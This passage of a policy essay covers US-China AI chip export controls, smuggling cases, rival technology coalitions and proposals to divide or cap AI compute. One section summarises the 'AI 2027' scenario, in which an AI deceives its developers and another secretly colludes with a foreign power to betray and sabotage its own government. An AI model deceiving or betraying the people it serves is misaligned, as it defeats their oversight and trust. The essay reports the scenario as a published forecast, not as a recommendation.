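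BIS closed this gap a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, the new rule replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. Sellers also had to report weaker chips in advance, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

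| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Allowed until 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then licensed |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted, then licensed from 2026 |

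The H20 was poor for training models but good for answering users. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Nvidia had put its effort into memory speed, which the thresholds did not cover, just as navies turned to cruisers after the 1922 naval treaty limited battleships.

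### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on chips it had planned to sell there. Three months later the administration reversed itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had made H20 sales part of a deal under which China would export rare-earth magnets again, and Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

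Trump went further in December and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, if the government received 25%. The government arranged to collect this money as an import tariff, since the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) made the change official in January. BIS would now consider licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case instead of presuming refusal, and a seller could not send China more than half as many as it sold in the United States.

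In less than a year, the most powerful Nvidia AI chip that a Chinese company could hope to buy legally had gone from the H20 to nothing, back to the H20 and then up to the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for these sales. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits him with helping to win the reversal. He argued that the United States gains influence when Chinese developers depend on American chips. That argument supports selling the chips, but it does not explain why the US Treasury takes a quarter of the price, since the fee does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese army.

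### Rare earths and refused chips

China first used minerals to respond directly to chip controls in December 2024. The day after the United States restricted sales of the fast memory used in AI chips, China banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. In April 2025, it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. This had more effect than the earlier ban. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States and Europe had stopped work for lack of rare-earth magnets.

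The clearest exchange of one control for another came that autumn. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by companies on it. Ten days later, China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed the right to require licences for foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its new rule for a year. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes the US suspension. The wider trade truce now runs to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

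Washington also held back without announcing it. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Washington had avoided blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies that officials had flagged as security risks, so as not to raise tensions with Beijing (Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*).

China raised objections to the chips it had won back. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Lutnick had said that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip, so that Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

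The H200 met similar resistance. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales that Washington had licensed, according to an Associated Press report carried in Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping the chip to China. Mint reported that Bessent attributed a "paucity" of orders to China's efforts to develop competing chips. Beijing probably wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic makers, even if China's AI developers had less compute in the meantime. Weak demand is a less likely cause, since Chinese companies were renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries at the time.

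### Chips sold, smuggled and made in China

Despite these refusals, Nvidia still earned a lot from Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8% of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026, Observer reports from a company filing. At that rate, they would spend more in a year than the $17 billion recorded for the year to January 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the older one is based on billing location, while the newer one is based on customers' headquarters and includes goods that Chinese companies bought for use elsewhere. Few H200s were entering China, so some of the money probably paid for equipment in foreign data centres.

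Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, and allege that they smuggled billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*). Prosecutions give only a minimum, which depends on how hard the government looks for smuggling.

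There is also no reliable public count of chips made in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Kessler had reason to give a low figure because he was defending the controls, and Huawei's plan may be optimistic. China's output depends heavily on chipmaking machines and memory that the United States and its allies also restrict.

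The export controls probably accelerated a policy that Beijing would have pursued anyway. China had been subsidising its chip industry on a large scale since 2014, and the controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from that industry, which they had mostly avoided while they could get Nvidia's chips. Huang, however, has cited China's progress as proof that the controls failed. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that the ban had pushed Beijing to invest aggressively in its own suppliers (Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*).

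### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

Much of the dispute over smuggling concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of the Chinese gaming company 7Road and spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. The *Times* reported allegations that Megaspeed either kept the chips abroad for Chinese companies to use or sent them on to China. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls.

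Shipping the chips to China without a licence was illegal, but until November 2026 most companies believed they could legally rent them out to Chinese customers from Malaysia. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026.

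At the end of October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American officials knew of a connection between Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom they suspected of passing information to Beijing. Jensen Huang later acknowledged a relationship with her but said he had not believed she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later because it was satisfied with his candour, as CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) reports. China denies the espionage claim. No public investigation has established it, and there is no public evidence that Jensen Huang knowingly helped an intelligence operation or that Nvidia lost secrets, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*.

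Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers containing restricted Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a customer who would divert them (Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*). He had previously denied that such diversion was happening, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who questioned him privately two days earlier and spoke to reporters afterwards (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). Nvidia plans to use a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips.

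### The rule on remote access

On 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, BIS released a rule against remote access. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content. Bessent had spent months pushing for action, with support from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, while Lutnick wanted looser limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although the Commerce Department normally handles chip controls. Huang's resignation removed the best-known opponent of such limits just as Trump was choosing between his advisers.

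National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the terms in detail:

- **Rented compute.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work.
- **Existing customers.** A foreign data centre that already provides this much must obtain a licence within 90 days. If the count began on 19 November, when the rule was due to take effect, the deadline is 17 February 2027.
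- **Riskier destinations.** Most chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the user is an American company that files monthly reports.
- **Exemption.** Data centres may still provide compute for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show, if they notify BIS.

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers a foreign company that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese one. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could buy the finished model without using the chips itself.

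Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their maximum speed, which is common in training, those chips would take a little over four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3. They would take about seven years to train a model with as much compute as Epoch estimates for GPT-5. The limit therefore allows research and modest commercial services but rules out frontier training unless a company can evade it. A company could try to evade it by renting just under the limit at several data centres and hiding the links between them.

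The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers. BIS now says that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts will surprise many companies in China and South-East Asia. A court might reject that reading. Enforcement also depends on foreign data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers, the kind of check that Bessent accuses Nvidia of failing to make on Megaspeed.

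China's commerce ministry said the United States was abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The trade truce expires five weeks before the February deadline, so the two governments will probably be discussing its renewal while the affected data centres apply for licences.

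### Whether a lead pays for caution

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines to make them (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). His argument is partly about safety. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that denying chips to China would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully while staying ahead. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The controls are also a main reason American companies have so much more compute than Chinese ones.

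But a lead over China helps only if American companies use it to slow down. Their nearest competitors are usually other American companies, which the export controls do not affect. A seven-month lead over DeepSeek gives OpenAI no extra time to test a model if it expects Anthropic to release a similar one next month. American developers would need an agreement among themselves, or a law, to use the buffer that Amodei describes for caution. Without one, the controls slow China down but leave the pace in the United States much the same.

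Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to contain China's rise, which can spoil talks about safety. A request to test models before release is harder to trust when it comes from a government that is also trying to stop those models from being trained. Bloomberg suggested before the Shenzhen summit that the dispute over hardware could affect the AI dialogue (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The dispute had clearly affected the 2024 talks in Geneva.

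Even so, China has agreed to several modest measures while under strict controls, including the Lima statement and the incident channel. Xi appealed for coordination at Shenzhen three days after the remote-access rule, and China's account of that meeting did not mention chips. But He Weiwen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times (2026) that Washington must deal with the friction it had caused. Chip controls do not seem to prevent agreements in which China gives up little. China would find a limit on training compute much harder to accept, because it would be promising to stay behind in something the United States was already denying it.

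### Trading controls for safety commitments

American officials told the *Los Angeles Times* before the Shenzhen summit that export controls were not up for negotiation in the AI talks. Daniel Remler of CNAS expected Chinese officials to raise them anyway, since he considers the controls the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. The record of the trade talks makes the American position hard to believe, because Washington has eased or suspended export controls in return for minerals, money and calm relations. But it has not publicly asked for anything on AI safety in exchange.

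The loudest calls to negotiate over export controls come from China, where officials usually describe lifting them as correcting a wrong, not as half of a bargain. In the United States, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that neither country could win an AI arms race and that the two should cooperate instead. They were arguing against the whole policy of confrontation, which is broader than proposing to trade particular chips for particular promises. Huang wants to sell more chips for commercial and strategic reasons and does not make the sales conditional on safety, while Amodei would not sell China the chips at all.

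One problem with a direct trade is that chips are hard to take back once delivered. If China received 500,000 H200s in return for a promise to test its models and then broke the promise, it would still have the chips. Rented compute suits a bargain better. Washington could license a Chinese developer to use a foreign data centre for three months at a time, on condition that the developer tested each new model for hacking ability before publishing its weights. Outsiders could run their own tests on the published model, and Washington could refuse the next licence if the developer had ignored a serious danger, although by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

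China would also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep its side of such a bargain. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules, but the United States restricted it anyway, then allowed it again within months. A Chinese company that relied on rented American chips could lose them in the next dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, however carefully it tested its models. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it already takes this risk seriously. As China makes more of its own chips, it will offer less for American ones, so the controls may be most useful as a bargaining tool now, though few people in Washington want to use them that way.

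Congress may also limit what a president can offer. Meeks plans public hearings on Nvidia after Democrats take control in January 2027, and politicians in both parties have cited the scandal in calling for stricter controls. If Congress wrote the present thresholds into law, Trump or a successor could no longer relax them in a deal with Xi without another vote in Congress.

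## Two technology spheres and proposals to divide them by agreement

The United States drew its chip boundary alone and has moved it several times. Washington has been gathering countries that would rely on American chips, models and rules, and Beijing has been doing the same with Chinese ones. Spheres that form through rivalry have no agreed limits, because each government wants its own to be as large as possible. In a division by agreement, each government would accept a limit and leave the rest to the other, as Britain and Russia did in Persia. There is no public record of either government proposing to divide AI markets this way. The closest examples are a trade deal about toys and corn, a work of fiction, and some ideas for sharing compute.

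### The rule with three tiers

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that grouped countries by their access to American AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy them almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused.

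Each of the other 120 or so countries was capped at a basic allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100 chips, up to 2027. Companies that met security standards could exceed it. An American cloud provider approved under the rule still had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one of these countries.

Those middle countries included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland, several of which considered themselves close friends of the United States. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

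### The American coalition

Trump preferred promoting exports to rationing them. His July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Government lenders can help finance the packages that the Commerce Department selects. A country that buys a whole package has less reason to add Chinese parts, though the order does not require buyers to refuse them.

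Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") is the diplomatic side of this policy. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that the declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, and that 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. The group works on minerals, energy, chips and data centres. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that one project, Pax Pass, would speed members' shipments of AI equipment through Panama. The declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

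On 15 November 2026, ten of the members went a little further and agreed on what they want to protect. Their San Francisco Declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), says sensitive technology includes anything essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The declaration proposes five working groups but contains no common export list or penalties, and it does not name China.

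Singapore was one of the ten, but the next day the US Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access. The rule requires a licence for most advanced chips bound for Singapore, so membership of the American group evidently does not guarantee access to American chips.

### China's coalition, models and chips

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review (*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Stanciuc put the total at 38 countries by 19 August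 (*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, and the Russian business site Klerk.ru still listed 38 signatories.

Any sovereign state can join WAICO, whatever its form of government. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places in AI over five years. But Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* points out that the organisation so far has no way of raising a budget, no clear list of projects and no binding standards. The article also observes that a country can join both WAICO and Pax Silica without contradicting itself, because Pax Silica deals with materials and WAICO with norms.

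China's open-weight models probably extend its influence further than WAICO does, because anyone can download them without joining an organization. Chinese chips have spread much less. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, apparently without completing a sale. Huawei has since shown the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many chips to train large models, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). But Chinese developers are so short of compute that they could use nearly everything Huawei makes.

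The two spheres can overlap inside a single machine. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur, for example, can run a Chinese DeepSeek model on American Nvidia chips, which makes it hard to assign the hospital to either sphere. In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, García-Herrero (2026) argues that governments can restrict the supply of hardware, but that software spreads too easily for the two spheres to separate completely.

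### CoCom and the Soviet copy of IBM's computers

The West tried a much more complete separation during the Cold War. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, eventually had 17 members and closed in 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, and each government enforced them under its own laws. From the 1970s CoCom used a formula to rate computers by how fast they processed data, much as American rules now rate chips.

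The allies often disagreed about how much trade to give up. In 1982 President Reagan used sanctions to try to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments told them to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. Companies also cheated. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for cutting submarine propellers. American officials said the tools made Soviet submarines quieter. The deal became public only in 1987, several years after the machines arrived.

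In an earlier division of technology, the Soviet Union was the side cut off, and it responded by copying American computers. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same software. Soviet institutes were then building several kinds of computer that could not run one another's programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided that it and its East European allies would build machines compatible with the System/360. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the fastest Soviet computer, opposed copying IBM, and some of his colleagues wanted to work with the British company ICL instead. But compatibility would give Soviet users access to a huge library of IBM software that they could not have written quickly themselves.

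The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/370. Soviet designers were tied to choices that IBM had made years earlier. For each new generation they had to wait for IBM's design, work out how it functioned and reproduce it with poorer components. The programme also took engineers and factories away from original designs. By the 1980s Western specialists commonly estimated that Soviet computing was up to a decade behind, and further behind in some areas.

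The decision to copy explains only part of that lag. Soviet factories made unreliable components, and no competitor forced them to improve, so original Soviet designs would have suffered too. The copies did give Soviet users thousands of compatible machines. CoCom made IBM's machines difficult to buy, but it did not force the Soviet government to copy them.

China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was. Its companies sell worldwide and publish original research, and for decades they bought Western equipment freely. Distillation creates some of the same dependence, because a developer that trains on another company's outputs must wait for that company to produce a better model. But a lag in computing does not guarantee military weakness, since the Soviet Union matched the United States in long-range missiles while its computers fell further behind.

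### What separation would cost

Economists estimate the cost of separation by modelling the world with and without it. In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assumed that countries would align with rival hubs and stop trading high-tech goods across the divide. Companies would then have fewer suppliers, and knowledge would spread more slowly. In their model, many countries lost about 5% of their output. For the United States today, that would be roughly $1.5 trillion a year.

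The economists Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers modeled a split between American and Chinese blocs for the World Trade Organization in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022). They assigned countries to blocs largely by their votes at the United Nations and made trade between the blocs prohibitively expensive. By 2040, some regions were up to 12% worse off. Poorer regions lost most because the model assumes they learn a great deal from the technology they import. Without that assumption, the same barriers did far less damage.

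Both models describe a split much wider than AI alone. They also compare it with a world of fairly open trade, which no longer exists, so some of the loss they estimate has already occurred. Neither includes any gain in security, which is the reason governments give for separating. If AI makes economies much more productive, as its developers predict, countries cut off from the leading AI systems could lose more than the models suggest. Open-weight models would reduce that loss for as long as people could still download them.

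Individual companies can see their own losses more clearly. According to InfoCom, Nvidia said in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre chip market. Nvidia added that its absence had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers.

### A list of harmless goods

The United States and China have agreed on one boundary, between goods that neither considers sensitive and all other goods. After their May summit in Beijing, they created a Board of Trade to manage commerce in the non-sensitive goods. In September, each government listed about $30 billion of imports from the other that would face lower tariffs. China's list has 1,619 American items, including corn, wheat, medical equipment and coal, and the American list has 77 categories of Chinese goods, such as fireworks, tableware and soccer balls,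 according to AP's *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts*. Toys account for nearly half the value of the American list. Neither list includes chips, electric vehicles or batteries.

The deal matters more to American exporters than to Chinese ones. At the rate of trade AP reports for the first part of 2026, $30 billion is about 26% of a year's American exports to China but 7% of a year's Chinese exports to the US. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer put the American share at about 30%, according to Reuters' *China, US agree tariff cuts on $60b in goods*.

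By mid-November the cuts had not taken effect, and neither government had announced a date. Both will lower their tariffs at the same time once each has completed its own legal procedures, according to Financial Express' *US, China agree to lower tariffs on $60 billion in goods*. The board first met on 13 November, by video, The Straits Times reported.

In these lists, each government named goods for which it is willing to depend on the other. The arrangement needs no inspectors, because exporters will complain if their customers are still paying the old tariff. Because both governments act at the same time, they also avoid the quarrel over who moves first that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

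A similar list for AI would be harder to write, but it could start with commercial recommendation systems, which the American rule on remote access already exempts. The two governments could add other uses that worry neither of them, perhaps crop forecasting or translation. They would then need some way to confirm that a data centre approved for translation was not also training a forbidden model, a check that corn does not require.

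### Agreed shares of compute

Another idea is to give each country a fixed share of the world's compute, like the naval ratios of 1922. The United States has already set some shares without China's agreement. The withdrawn three-tier rule did so for most of the world, and the January 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200 tied sales in China to sales in the United States.

Negotiators who wanted to freeze the present ratio would first have to agree on how to measure it. The American advantage is about seven to one by the location of chips, but about 16 to one in the Institute for Progress's estimate, which includes rented compute. A freeze based on location would let Chinese companies rent more chips in Malaysia, while one based on ownership would require both governments to trace the customers of every large data centre in the world.

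The two countries would also need to agree on a unit for measuring computing power. Suppose a treaty allowed China one million of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips. Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 25 times as many low-precision operations a second and has twice the memory. China's allowance would therefore equal 40,000 of the Nvidia chips if measured by operations, or 500,000 if measured by memory, and each side would have a reason to prefer a different measure. Better training methods would also let both countries build stronger models with the compute they already had.

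China would be unlikely to accept a permanent share of one-seventh, or one-sixteenth, while its chip industry was growing. It might more readily accept a share that rose over time. For instance, the United States could let China's share grow by a fixed amount for each year in which inspectors found no violations. That would give China a reason to comply, but American politicians would have to defend a treaty that narrowed their country's lead.

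### The settlement in *AI 2027*

The most ambitious division appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, an American company discovers that its most advanced AI has been deceiving it, shuts the system down and builds safer ones. China's leading company is less careful. By 2028 both countries have superintelligent systems, which help their governments negotiate a way to avoid war.

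The apparent settlement between the two powers lasts about two years. The AI on the Chinese side does not share its government's goals, and it secretly agrees with the Americans to betray Beijing in return for a share of the resources of deep space. Around 2030 it sabotages the Communist Party's attempts to suppress protests, and the party falls. A world government follows, called the United Nations but plainly under American control.

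Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the scenario as a forecast and do not recommend this ending. It is a discouraging precedent for dividing AI, because one party signs an agreement that its own adviser has undermined. A government that let an AI system negotiate for it would first have to be sure that the system was loyal.

The scenario contains a better argument for sharing. If advanced AI creates enormous wealth, half of it may be almost as good as all of it. Suppose the total is 100 and its worth to a government grows with the square root of the amount received. A guaranteed half is then worth about 7.1, while an even chance of everything or nothing is worth 5 on average, so both governments should prefer to share. But this works only if they care about how much they have. A government that mainly wants more than its rival gains nothing from an equal split, however large the total.

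### Countries that want both

The United States has tried to make other countries choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter in which Washington tells partners that signing the Pax Silica declaration "is not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" (CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026)). The United States was preparing to warn about a dozen countries that joining WAICO would exclude them from Pax Silica. Chinese officials had also lobbied, offering South-East Asian governments "exclusive privileges" for their support, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*.

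Few governments seem eager to comply. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Singapore had helped found Pax Silica, but its government told parliament in September that it was considering an invitation to WAICO. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives were not very meaningful.

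Even willing partners protect their independence. The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and offered land for an industrial hub. In May, the head of the agency that owns the site said Manila had refused a US request for American law to apply there and for US staff to have diplomatic immunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity.

An agreed division would be worse for these countries than the present rivalry. Today a government that dislikes the terms of an American package can ask what China offers, and both powers know it. If Washington and Beijing promised to stay out of each other's markets, each could charge more and demand more in its own. The countries assigned to each sphere would probably try to get around the division, for instance by downloading models from the other side. They might also build more of their own technology,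 though few could afford to do so at the frontier.

### Taiwan

Any division into two spheres has to account for Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. In practice Taiwan already belongs to the American sphere. The three-tier rule placed it among the closest US partners, and in November 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers under American pressure. But Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and would not sign a text that assigned it to the American sphere. Washington could not agree to place Taiwan in the Chinese sphere without giving China control of the chips on which the American lead depends.

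Pax Silica is an example of how governments usually work around the dispute over Taiwan's status. According to Mondaq, Taiwan takes part without signing the declaration, and endorsed it through a joint statement by the two unofficial offices that handle its relations with the United States. An agreement to divide technology could likewise refer only to companies or types of chip, not places. Both governments could then sign it while still disagreeing about Taiwan, but the agreement would fail as soon as either tried to settle the dispute.

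Separation might also make a war over Taiwan more likely. If China bought no chips from Taiwan and could make its own, a blockade that halted TSMC's factories would hurt the United States and its allies far more than China. If American factories could replace TSMC, the United States would have less reason to defend the island. These effects are easy to exaggerate, because Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, and a war would still do enormous damage to both China and the United States.

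### Fewer quarrels and fewer records

Separate spheres would remove some causes of friction. The United States would have no chip smuggling to investigate if China no longer wanted American chips, and China could no longer shut American car factories by withholding magnets if the United States had its own supply. Each government would be less able to coerce the other, so each might fear the other less.

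But the same dependence also lets each country punish the other for cheating. In October 2025 both governments suspended new export controls because each could hurt the other's industry. If either broke a future AI agreement, the other could likewise withhold something its rival needs. Two countries that had stopped trading in technology would have to threaten each other with something else, such as tariffs on toys or, far more dangerously, military force.

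Dividing technology into two spheres would also make it harder to check compliance with an agreement. The American and Soviet economies had few ties in 1972, but the two governments could limit missile launchers because satellites could count them. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot count the chips inside, so a government needs records from the few companies that make and sell the chips. When American officials investigated Megaspeed, they could ask Nvidia what it had sold.

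Washington has no such records for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Public estimates of how many AI chips Huawei produced in 2025 differ by about 100,000. Negotiators trying to cap China's compute would start with that much uncertainty about one company's output in one year. The uncertainty would grow if China also learned to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, because sales of foreign machines now give outsiders a rough idea of how much Chinese factories can produce.

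Separate spheres also would not stop an accident in one from spreading to the other. Stray AI agents and downloaded models can cross the internet whether or not the two countries trade chips. Both governments would still need the incident channel, but fewer of their engineers and companies would know the other side's systems well enough to help.

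## Proposed limits on advanced AI and how they would be checked

Dividing technology into two spheres would leave each country free to build more powerful AI within its own. A few proposals would slow or stop that work. The most detailed is a draft treaty from 2025 that would cap the size of training runs and let American and Chinese inspectors into each other's data centres. Another relies on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI argued for a slower pace, but prominent Chinese experts rejected the idea. Any limit the two governments agreed on would need checks that engineers have only partly built.

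### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has warned for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty to halt the most dangerous work until scientists know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty therefore aims to include nearly every country, with the United States and China in charge.

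| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run of up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors see the code and data; the American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Training run above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ | Forbidden |
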